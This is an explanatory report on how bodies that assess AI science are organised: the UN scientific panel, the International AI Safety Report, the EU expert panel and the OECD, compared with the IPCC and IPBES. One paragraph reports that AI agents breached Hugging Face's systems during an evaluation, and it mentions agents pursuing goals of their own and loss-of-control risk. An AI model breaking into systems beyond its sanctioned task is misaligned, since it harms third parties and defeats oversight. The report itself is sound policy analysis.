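# Organising the Scientific Assessment of AI Across Bodies with Different Mandates and Timelines

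## What a scientific assessment is and who assesses AI

A scientific assessment is a structured judgement by experts of what existing research shows, written for decision-makers. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025) traces the model of government-commissioned assessment to 1955, when the UN General Assembly set up a scientific committee, UNSCEAR, to evaluate the effects of atomic radiation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) followed in 1988, and IPBES, which assesses biodiversity and ecosystem services, in 2012. The first assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) with wide government backing appeared in interim form in May 2024, and the UN General Assembly appointed its own AI panel in February 2026.

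Procedures vary between bodies, but the main steps are similar. An authority, usually a government or a group of governments, requests the report and sets its scope. Authors collect the published research and, for AI, also a good deal of grey literature, meaning company, government and institute reports that no journal has reviewed. They judge how much weight to give each study, work out where results agree or only seem to, and state how confident they are. Outside reviewers then comment on the drafts. The last step is approving the text. In the IPCC, government delegates approve the summary line by line, while in other bodies the scientists make the final decision. Much of the dispute about AI assessment concerns this step.

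The main difference between a scientific assessment and original research is that assessors run no experiments of their own. An assessment can therefore be no better than the studies available. Assessors add a judgement on the evidence as a whole, which no single study offers and a minister's office rarely has the time to make. Velasco and colleagues describe the job as making sense of scientific consensus. That description fits AI badly, as they partly concede when they observe that scientists do not yet agree on what AI is or what effects it can have. Where no consensus exists, the accurate finding may be that the evidence is thin or that the experts are split.

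A model evaluation is a test of a particular AI system, for instance to find out whether it can break into a computer network. It produces new evidence, which an assessment may then weigh. In the summer of 2026, for example, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction) breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation at OpenAI. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a September press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, presented the UN experts' assessment of the incident. The experts considered it alongside wider research on agents that pursue goals of their own, and distinguished what had happened from what might happen with more capable systems.

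Policy advisers recommend a course of action, whereas scientific assessors are supposed to inform a decision without recommending one. Their work is usually described as "policy-relevant but not prescriptive". In the oldest example, UNSCEAR, scientists evaluate the risks of radiation, and regulators such as the International Atomic Energy Agency draw on the results when they set standards. The UN has set up both kinds of body for AI, beginning with an advisory one. The Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which sat in 2023 and 2024, gave policy advice, including a recommendation that led to the creation of a scientific panel that may not prescribe policy.

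Scientific assessment is harder to separate from policy recommendation in practice than in principle. In its September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, and not only of how companies govern themselves. This is not a recommendation, but a diplomat could hardly read it as neutral on who should act.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

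Whether people use an assessment depends on more than its accuracy. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, proposed the three qualities by which people now commonly judge such work. Credibility is the reader's belief that the information meets scientific and technical standards. Relevance, which they call salience, means that the information bears on a choice the reader faces and arrives in time for it. Legitimacy means that readers see the process of making the report as unbiased, fair, and attentive to the interests and circumstances of the people it affects.

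All of these are perceptions, so the same report can succeed with one audience and fail with another. Cash and colleagues give the example of a state geological survey's study of a shrinking aquifer in the United States. State officials trust the study because the survey employs good geologists and submits to peer review. Landowners distrust it because they think those geologists do not know the conditions on their land.

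A report also needs a minimum of every quality, and a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. For example, the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s was written for the countries that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, but they had little interest in the questions the scientists had chosen and largely ignored it. The IPCC's weak point in its early years was legitimacy, because participants from developing countries began to ask why so few of their own scientists were taking part.

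Improving one quality of an assessment can weaken another. If government delegates help choose the questions, the report is more likely to be relevant to their needs, but it may lose credibility because outsiders are more likely to suspect that politics shaped the answers. Isolating the scientists from the delegates has the opposite effect. Organisers can reduce this conflict by involving stakeholders and experts at different stages, as the US National Assessment of climate change did. Regional groups of stakeholders first helped set the agenda, and a smaller group of experts then did the analysis.

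This framework rests on case studies, so it is fair to ask how far to trust it. The 2002 paper compares four, on water management in the Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, international agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries. The journal article that followed, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), drew on more than 30, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper on eruption warnings. These studies concern sustainable development, where private companies do not hold most of the evidence, whereas AI companies often hold most of the evidence about their own systems. Cash and colleagues also maintain that the minimum levels exist without saying where they lie, and they admit that they have found no formula for the balance. Their terms are therefore good for diagnosing why an assessment went unread, but much weaker for predicting which design will work.

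### The bodies that assess AI

The six bodies most relevant to this report differ in who requested their work, who has the final say over it, and how close they are to a regulator.

| Body | Who commissioned it | Scope | How often it reports | Who writes | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) | UN General Assembly, 2025 | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military | Every year, with optional thematic briefs | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | The Panel itself, without UN review |
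| International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) | UK government, 2023 | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | About once a year: January 2025, February 2026 | Independent experts under Yoshua Bengio | The chair and the writers; government nominees advise |
| Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | Its member governments | AI policy, economic effects, capabilities and risks | No fixed cycle | Secretariat staff, often with expert groups | For many papers, a committee of member governments |
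| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Member governments, 2024 | Methods for testing advanced AI | No fixed cycle | Staff of the national institutes | The participating institutes |
| Scientific panel of independent experts under the EU AI Act | EU legislators; the European Commission appoints | General-purpose AI models and systems | On request, or when the panel raises an alert | Up to 60 experts | The panel, under rules it agrees with its secretariat |
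| One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100), Stanford University | A standing committee, with a private endowment | Long-run effects of AI on people and society | Every five years | A study panel, mostly academics | The study panel; governments have no role |

The network of national institutes began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, after Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Safety Report began as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim publication by 75 experts. It covered only general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform many different tasks, because this kind of AI had advanced so fast. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice,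 the government commissioned the work in November 2023 and chose Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. Thirty countries, the European Union and the UN nominated advisers, but the writers kept full discretion over the content.

Several bodies in the table do other things besides assessment, or instead of it. The institutes in the network mostly test models and compare testing methods, so their work is closer to producing evidence than to weighing it. The OECD publishes analysis and also helps governments agree on policy principles. It keeps a public inventory of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, which is useful to assessors but is not itself an assessment. One entry, *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), describes the UN's body.

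Of the six bodies, the EU panel is the closest to enforcement. According to the European Commission's call for candidates (2025), it advises on which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, helps with tools and templates for measuring what models can do, and supports national market surveillance authorities that ask for it. The European Commission's implementing regulation (2025) caps the membership at 60. The panel adopts its procedures by a simple majority of members, but only on a proposal from its secretariat and with the secretariat's agreement, according to the European Commission's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025). The Commission appointed the experts on 1 June 2026, and they can alert its AI Office to systemic risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel's findings can therefore directly inform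 a regulator's decision about a specific company's model. None of the other five bodies has a comparable role, and the usual reasons for keeping assessment separate from regulation apply more strongly to this panel.

### The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN Panel has the broadest mandate of the six and the support of the most governments. Member states agreed to create it in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 and settled the details on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution provides for 40 members, serving three-year terms in a personal capacity, to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It excludes military uses from the scope of both the Panel and the intergovernmental forum it also created. The Panel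 must give the Assembly one summary report a year and may add thematic briefs, which are short reports on single issues.

According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied through an open call in the autumn of 2025. About one applicant in 65 got a seat. The Secretary-General drew up the list, which could include no UN employees and at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation. Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must continue to do so. In March 2026 the members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The rules require one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio also leads the Safety Report.

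States had adopted the resolution by consensus, but six months later the United States demanded a recorded vote on the list of members. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The debate, summarised in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, roughly followed the three qualities of legitimacy, credibility and relevance. The American delegate attacked the Panel's legitimacy by calling it a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine's complaint was about credibility. Its delegate said that the expert nominated by Russia had close links with Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. China wanted capacity-building to be a core issue for the Panel, in effect asking it to be relevant to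 countries that are still trying to get access to AI.

Governments do not approve what the Panel writes. Its members brief the Assembly up to twice a year and hear delegates' views, but states have no further formal influence on the text. According to the Panel's FAQ, its findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. The resolution has no clause on the matter, so this protection depends on that omission and on the Panel's own account of how it operates.

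The IPCC and IPBES each have a plenary of member governments that decides their rules of procedure, as Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. States could not agree on detailed principles for the AI Panel and adopted a vague text instead. Britain's delegate responded by urging the new members to decide among themselves how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they decided.

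According to Oweke, states also did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to staff the Panel alone, and called on the wider UN system. The head of that office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. Funding must come from existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, which donors must allow the UN to make public.

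The Panel's task is to synthesise existing research, so it will normally report after that research exists. Thematic briefs are its only instrument for reporting sooner. Its FAQ describes it as an early-warning system, but that description deserves some caution because the resolution does not mention early warning.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, created alongside the Panel, is a yearly meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups discuss cooperation on matters such as safety, human rights and the gap in AI capacity between rich and poor countries, but the meeting has no power to regulate. The Panel must present its annual report there, which gives every delegation the same evidence at the same time. This most helps countries with few AI experts of their own. The Center on International Cooperation's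 *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) describes the Dialogue as the political track and the Panel as its scientific backbone.

It also ties the scientists to a diplomatic calendar. The first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, five days after the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its *Preliminary Report*, so delegates had little time to read it. The Panel promised its first comprehensive report for 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), and it is due for the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May. The co-chairs of that meeting, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, must also consult governments on priorities for AI governance, as input to a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. At that review, the General Assembly may decide whether the Panel's terms of reference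 continue. The members' terms run until February 2029, but governments could revisit the Panel's mandate when it has delivered only one full report.

### Four views on how to organise the work

Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes bodies of this kind as a fragile equilibrium, because governments need assessments attuned to political realities and scientists need freedom from political influence. Even people who accept this disagree about how to organise the work. Some want governments to review and approve the text, as they do in the IPCC, arguing that officials find it harder to dismiss a finding they have agreed to. Others would give independent scientists the final say and limit governments to commissioning the report and commenting on it. A third group prefers several bodies, each with its own scope and speed, to a single report meant to serve every purpose.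 Other critics put open disagreement first, along with independence from both AI companies and governments. Among them, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the UN Panel has yet to show how it secures the independence that gives it its value.

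## The case for assessments written with governments

A government can easily dismiss a finding it dislikes in a report by outside scientists, but dismissing it is harder if the government's own officials helped choose the question, commented on the drafts and agreed to the wording of the finding. This is the main reason for involving governments. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) applied this argument to AI a year before the General Assembly created the UN Panel.

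The paper by Pouget and colleagues followed a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and an AI governance group at Oxford. They first recommended that the UN concentrate on bringing governments together, which it does better than other hosts. Scientists and policymakers would write a report jointly, as they do in the IPCC, over a cycle of several years. Pouget and colleagues accepted that this report would be slower and less independent, so they also wanted a separate, scientist-led report on advanced AI.

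In their view, scientific rigour alone does not persuade governments to treat a report as a fair basis for joint action. Governments also want the report to reflect their own situation. Tony Oweke likewise observes in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments grant legitimacy to bodies that respond to their priorities and take account of the politics around a decision.

Governments' priorities can differ a good deal from other people's. In the more than 1,500 written submissions sent before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. If scientists alone choose the questions, they may carefully answer ones that many governments did not ask. People who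 fear that governments would steer an assessment away from safety will also find these rankings worrying.

Joint drafting may also be useful whatever the final text says. Officials who work through a summary with its authors learn how firm each finding is and get to know the scientists and their counterparts from other countries. Many of these officials go on to negotiate in other forums or write policy at home. Pouget and colleagues therefore count the process of reaching consensus as a political benefit in its own right.

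Pouget and colleagues also advised against a purely technical, scientist-led panel under the UN, which is close to what states later set up. Such a panel might say less about AI risks than a specialised body would, because the UN has many other AI issues to cover, and it would still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every member state. Their example of light government involvement was UNSCEAR, the UN's radiation committee. Governments supply it with data, commission its reports and comment on drafts, but do not approve them. They thought this worked because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee stays away from economic benefits and safety standards, neither of which holds for AI.

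The evidence for the argument is mostly the example of the IPCC. Pouget and colleagues do not try to separate the effect of government approval from the effects of good science and of a climate treaty whose members needed the reports. They also concede that similar bodies set up later have not had the same success.

### How the IPCC produces a report

The IPCC is an organisation of governments, although scientists write its reports. Its 195 member states make all major decisions in plenary sessions, as the IPCC's *Principles and Procedures* requires. They also elect a bureau of scientists, which oversees the work between sessions.

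A report begins with scoping, for which governments and observer organisations nominate experts to a meeting that drafts a chapter outline. The plenary then discusses the outline, makes any changes it wants, and agrees on it along with a schedule and budget. Governments have their greatest influence on the report's relevance at this stage, because authors will give little space to a question that the outline leaves out.

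Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, but the bureau of the working group responsible for the report selects them, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IPCC Key points for understanding its role and functioning*. Coordinating lead authors run the chapters, lead authors write the sections, and contributing authors supply text, graphs or data on particular points.

IPCC authors write two full drafts. The National Academies' *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication*, which reproduces an older version of the IPCC's rules, divides the review into three stages. Outside experts normally have eight weeks, and at least six, to comment on the first draft. Governments and experts then comment on the second draft. Finally, governments review the summary for policymakers, the short front section that most officials will read.

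Each chapter also has review editors, who do not write it. According to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), they check that the authors properly consider every substantive comment, advise them on contentious points, and ensure that the text reflects genuine scientific controversies. Government comments go through the same process as any other reviewer's. The authors must consider a finance ministry's objection but need not accept it.

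At an IPCC approval session, government delegates go through the summary line by line with the authors in the room. They work by consensus, so a sentence stays open until no delegation objects. The IPCC has described this as "word-by-word" approval, according to IISD, which reports on environmental negotiations. Delegates may ask for a sentence to be clearer, more cautious or differently balanced, and the authors are there to make sure the new wording still matches the chapters. If a government cannot agree, it may ask the IPCC to record its view.

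Governments then accept the full report. The IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2013) distinguishes acceptance from approval. By accepting a report, governments agree that it gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of its subject, but they do not negotiate its text. Authors may still have to adjust a chapter to make it consistent with the approved summary.

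Governments control the outline, scientists assess the evidence, and the two share control of the summary. A delegate who has agreed to a sentence will find it awkward to call that sentence one-sided at the next round of climate talks. But the process is slow, with each cycle taking five to seven years, and critics say that the search for agreement weakens the text.

### What IPBES does differently

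IPBES, the biodiversity body, has the same basic structure, with a plenary of member governments, expert authors, outside review and an approved summary. It differs mainly in how it chooses its subjects and what it accepts as evidence.

The IPCC has three permanent working groups, on the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways of limiting it. IPBES instead invites requests, including from governments and biodiversity treaty bodies, and its plenary decides which to take up. Member states help to set the objectives, scope and outline of each assessment. IPBES then forms a group of experts for the assessment and dissolves it afterwards. According to Oweke, its assessments take about three years. An AI body organised this way could assess a subject such as AI in schools when enough governments asked for it, without making it a permanent part of its programme.

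IPBES also draws on a wider range of evidence than the IPCC, whose authors rely mainly on peer-reviewed research. IPBES authors use more grey literature, if they judge it relevant and credible. They also consider indigenous and local knowledge, which is what communities have learned from living in a place and using its land, plants and animals. A fishing community, for example, may know that a species has declined long before a biologist publishes a survey. IPBES seeks contributions from these communities and others with a stake in the subject more actively and formally than the IPCC does.

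The rules on grey literature matter more for AI than for biodiversity. Pouget and colleagues point out that AI researchers often publish important work without waiting for peer review, and that companies hold much of the newest data. An AI assessment that strictly followed IPCC practice would leave out a large part of its subject. What teachers, nurses or moderators notice about the AI systems they work with is a rough equivalent of local knowledge, but few people have tried to collect it for an assessment.

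This flexibility has had drawbacks. According to Pouget and colleagues, IPBES reports have been less consistent and less relevant to policy, and a 2019 review found that the platform needed to do more to involve important stakeholders and feed its results into policy. They also describe its approval of summaries as typically less detailed than the IPCC's, though the formal difference is small because IPBES rules also define approval as line-by-line agreement.

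### How states argued over the UN Panel

When states began designing the UN Panel in January 2025, many of them wanted something like the IPCC. Speaking jointly with China in February, the Group of 77 (2025), the bloc of developing countries that Oweke represented, asked for a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by member states, and working groups of independent scientists. It also wanted the Panel to be able to commission studies where research was missing, particularly on developing countries.

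The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, who led the talks, started from a different model. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which they compiled at the end of February, describes a body of independent experts with no plenary and a selection committee to oversee nominations. In March the Group of 77 (2025) "strongly" rejected the selection committee. It argued that only a structure with several tiers and clear roles for states and scientists could balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility.

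Over the next five months the role of governments grew and then shrank again.

| Text | Who would choose the experts | Formal role of governments |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February 2025 | A selection committee, after open nominations | No body of their own in the Panel |
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General, who would appoint 20 | The Assembly would elect a 40-member advisory committee |
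| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20, half from the states' side and half named by the Secretary-General | A Plenary on AI would meet twice a year and comment on the work |
| Second revision, 4 June | The Secretary-General would propose 40 and the Assembly would appoint them | One discussion a year with the Assembly |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | The same | Up to two discussions a year with the Assembly |

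The zero draft, the first full text for negotiation, was an attempt at compromise. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), the 20 experts would have overseen everything the Panel produced, with contributions from the elected committee. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) built on this idea by proposing a council of 40 states alongside the expert committee. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) sets out the plan in detail. Experts would draft the annual report, and the council could review it and add footnotes, so a government could record its disagreement without changing the scientists' text. States would have much less say than they do under line-by-line approval, but the process would be much quicker.

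The first revision came closest to what the developing countries had asked for. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) explains that the revision's Plenary on AI would have been a subsidiary body of the General Assembly. The Plenary would have elected half of the appointment committee and given the Panel its views, but would not have approved reports.

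The second revision, three weeks later, dropped the plenary. In their covering letter, the two ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), said it contained "bridging proposals" for the points on which states differed. They hoped to move soon to a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a delegation objects by a deadline. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported that the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, would not support the new draft. Global Partners Digital, a civil society organisation that campaigns for human rights in digital policy, itself objected that without the appointment committee states would have too much control over the choice of experts.

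Oweke attributes the outcome to a dispute between North and South. He writes that developing countries wanted a link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance, and that richer countries fervently opposed any channel for government influence. He took part on one side, and his description of the link as "tenuous" is hard to reconcile with the developing countries' bloc's own statements, which asked for a full plenary and an elected bureau. The rest of his account fits the record. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, said the EU had consistently prioritised the Panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

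The lack of a plenary also helps explain the missing rules of procedure. Without one, states would have had to write the rules into the resolution itself, including details such as how drafts are reviewed and how experts make decisions. They settled for a vague text instead, which Oweke attributes to political expediency. That text left the Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs to both write and administer the rules.

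Developing countries got some changes in return. Compared with the June draft, the UN General Assembly's final text doubled the number of discussions with the co-chairs to two a year and added a paragraph on capacity-building. It also limited each nationality to two members and required disclosure of conflicts of interest, which the draft had only requested. The Group of 77 (2025) joined the consensus but reminded the Assembly that it had wanted a strong intergovernmental framework.

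Governments held the first of these discussions with the co-chairs on 19 June 2026, twelve days before the first report came out. The European Union said at the meeting that it looked forward to the report (*EU Statement*, 2026). Delegates could therefore tell the co-chairs what they hoped to read, but they had no published findings to question. In an IPCC review, they would have had a draft to question.

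### The vote on the members

The United States demanded a vote on the Panel's members and lost it by 117 to 2 on 12 February 2026. Its allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list, as did Russia and China (AP, 2026). Two of the Assembly's 193 members abstained, and 72 did not vote.

Lauren Lovelace, the American delegate, charged that the UN was exceeding its mandate. She said that it should keep to its core missions of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate or stifle a technology that will shape economic and strategic competition. Her government preferred to work with "like-minded nations" and would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. It also objected to the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

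The complaint about regulation is the weakest of these, because the Panel cannot regulate and its mandate forbids it even to prescribe policy. The complaint about selection is stronger. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates before the Secretary-General proposed his list, and the Assembly could then only accept or reject it as a whole. The first revision would have put a partly independent appointment committee in charge of the choice. Civil society groups had asked states to bring that committee back, although for very different reasons from the Trump administration's.

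As for authoritarian influence, the list contained two experts from China and two from the United States, all serving in a personal capacity. Ukraine objected only to the Russian nominee, Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation and ethics, and joined a statement by the European Union and others that welcomed the Panel. The United Nations' summary of the debate includes no reasons from Paraguay or Tunisia. Mexico and the Group of 77 (2026) regretted that anyone had called a vote.

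This episode gives some support to the case for involving governments. The United States had never agreed to any of the Panel's work, so it lost nothing by rejecting the Panel. But appointing members was the only decision about the Panel's work that states had kept for themselves, and they used it to argue about a Russian expert and Chinese influence. If governments had to approve a summary line by line, as they do at the IPCC, they could argue in the same way over every sentence.

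### Whether rivalry rules the model out

Many people doubt that governments could write an assessment of AI together, because the leading countries regard it as a source of national power. When approval requires consensus, a single delegation can hold up a sentence, and the contentious sentences about AI often concern which country is ahead. For instance, according to the UN Panel's preliminary report, the United States accounts for roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for 15 per cent. In an IPCC-style session, both governments would have had to accept that sentence and whatever the summary said about its consequences.

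Pouget and colleagues saw this problem in 2024, when they wrote that AI is more entangled in geopolitics than climate change is, and harder to measure and predict, and that intergovernmental institutions were increasingly gridlocked. Relations between China and the United States have since become more difficult. Tanner and colleagues describe how, by the summer of 2026, China was gathering signatures for its own World AI Cooperation Organization and the United States was building a separate coalition around supply chains. Participants in their July discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much on AI unless the two countries first cooperated on particular issues.

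One reply is that climate change has always involved national interests too. Oil-exporting states have long sat in the IPCC's plenary, yet it has produced summaries that all its members approved. States also excluded military uses, the most sensitive part of AI, from the UN Panel's mandate. Pouget and colleagues would narrow the scope further by choosing the issues that most need international coordination and leaving out those that other international processes already cover.

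Another reply is that rivals have the most to gain from an agreed account of the facts. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who led research for the UN's earlier advisory body on AI, argues in the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* that technical consensus has to come before any global commitment to protect people from AI's harms. Two governments that disagree about what a system can do will find it hard to agree on limits for it. This is a good reason to want a shared assessment, but it doesn't show that governments must approve the text. Fournier-Tombs was writing about the UN Panel, which has no procedure for government approval.

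The United States did send a White House adviser to the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, five months after it voted against appointing the Panel's members. But giving a speech at a two-day meeting is much easier than spending a week agreeing a text with Chinese and Russian delegates.

Some diplomats who would sit in a plenary seem to have accepted that the Panel will work without one. A week before the vote, the ambassadors of Kenya and South Korea and Britain's interim deputy ambassador opened a meeting in New York on the year ahead. Kenya's delegation had negotiated for the Group of 77. According to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), participants agreed that the Panel's credibility depended on insulation from political and commercial pressure, and that the Panel needed clear rules on who writes, reviews and decides. They also recommended a small core team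 of writers with real authority. Governments could still add a plenary when they review the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, but only if the countries that opposed one in 2025 change their minds.

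## The case for a report by independent scientists

Pouget and colleagues wanted a separate report on advanced AI, with very little government involvement. Independent academics would have editorial control and publish at least once a year. Policymakers might endorse the list of questions, but they would not draft or approve the answers. Risks from the most capable AI systems change quickly and are hard to judge without technical knowledge, so a broad UN report would probably cover them too late and in too little depth.

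The Safety Report, which Britain commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, is the working example. An interim report appeared six months later, followed by a full edition in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. That is three reports in less than half the time of one IPCC cycle. IPCC assessments are much larger, which explains some of the difference, but the Safety Report also avoids the slowest diplomatic steps, since no plenary has to agree on its outline or approve its summary.

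Freedom from negotiation matters most where evidence is lacking. Nobody can measure what AI systems will do in 2030, so assessors who discuss it must assign likelihoods or describe scenarios, and governments have reasons to prefer some futures to others. Pouget and colleagues mention the accusation that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts to reach a compromise. The Safety Report can leave such questions open. Its interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, reported that some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely course, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. For the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) added forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios ranging from stagnation to accelerating progress. The scenarios came from the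 OECD, an organisation of governments, so governments do not always obstruct this kind of work.

Countries that build no advanced AI have their own reason to want such a report. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, compared AI with aviation at a summit in India in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Singapore makes no aircraft, she said, but it runs a large air hub, so it has to care how others build and maintain planes. Most governments will similarly depend on AI systems from abroad. They have little means of testing a developer's claims, but they can compare those claims with an assessment by outside scientists.

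### How the scientists work

The rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a document of 33 numbered paragraphs. It gives the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers, and content, including the wording. When the UK government announced these rules, it said that the IPCC and similar bodies had inspired them, but giving one person the final say over every sentence is very different from how the IPCC works.

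The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers who guide them. For the January 2025 edition, 28 people wrote under a lead writer and a scientific lead, and most of them worked at universities, think tanks or research institutes. The 2026 edition has more layers, with two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, working with three chapter leads, four core writers and a larger writing group.

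Governments take part through an advisory panel. Each country at the Bletchley summit could nominate one member, as could the UN, the European Union and later the OECD. Some countries chose academics and others chose officials, such as the American nominee to the first two reports, who worked at the Department of Commerce. The panel comments on drafts and must meet at least twice while a report is being written. The chair and the secretariat try to get its members to agree. If that fails, the chair decides, and members can have their differing views printed, as Ireland's nominee did in the interim report. The UK government expects panel members to promote the findings in their own countries.

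For the 2026 edition, specialists read early drafts of the sections. A full draft then went to the advisory panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers took up comments where they thought it appropriate. The rules don't provide for anyone like the IPCC's review editors, so reviewers have to trust the writers to consider their comments properly.

Writers may use sources that no journal has reviewed, provided the quality is high. Signs of quality include an original contribution, a clear account of methods and limitations, fair treatment of objections, and influence in the scientific community. These criteria leave a lot to judgement, and the last is hard to apply in a fast-moving field because a month-old paper has had little time to influence anyone. The reference list is more helpful to a sceptical reader because an asterisk marks every source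 that an AI company published and every preprint with at least half its authors from such companies.

The January 2025 edition covered research published before 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI released early test results for a model called o3, which did far better than earlier models in programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a signed note to the front of the edition, which the UK government published at the end of January. He acknowledged that on a test of abstract reasoning, o3 had made a breakthrough that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. The note also covered R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. Government delegates could hardly have agreed on such a text in time. But the note gave only Bengio's judgement and lacked the standing of a text by 96 experts. Since October 2025 the team has also published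 shorter updates, beginning with one to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

### What changed between editions

| | Interim report, May 2024 | First edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing experts | 75 | 96 | More than 100 |
| Countries on the advisory panel | 30 | 30 | 29 named |
| Organisations on the panel | EU, UN | EU, UN, OECD | EU, UN, OECD |
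| Scope | Risks of general-purpose AI | The same, with more topics | "Emerging risks" of general-purpose AI |
| Company reviewers | None | 14 | 18 |
| Civil society reviewers | A few British organisations | 19 | 30 |
| Host of the secretariat | UK AI Safety Institute, with the Quebec institute Mila | The same | The same, with the UK institute renamed |

The most important change in procedure came after the interim report, when Bengio invited companies to submit evidence because they drive most advances in AI and also research its risks. He had kept them out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers of the first full edition, and OpenAI joined them for the second. The UK government's web page for the 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), states that neither industry nor governments had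 any influence over the content, but its next sentence mentions valuable input from industry leaders. It would be more accurate to say that companies and governments could comment but had no vote.

### Why the scope is narrow

The interim report gives three reasons for covering only general-purpose AI: the technology was progressing rapidly, its risks were less well studied, and there was little time to write the report. It excludes "narrow" AI, which does a single task such as screening job applicants, except where research on it helps explain the risks of general-purpose systems. It also leaves out autonomous weapons, which governments discuss elsewhere.

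After the interim report, Bengio said he wanted to cover the environment and the global "AI divide" in more depth. The first full edition gave each its own section, and did the same for bias, privacy, copyright and market concentration. A year later, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped the separate sections on all six subjects. They kept cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and labour markets, and added a section on whether AI weakens people's ability to make their own decisions.

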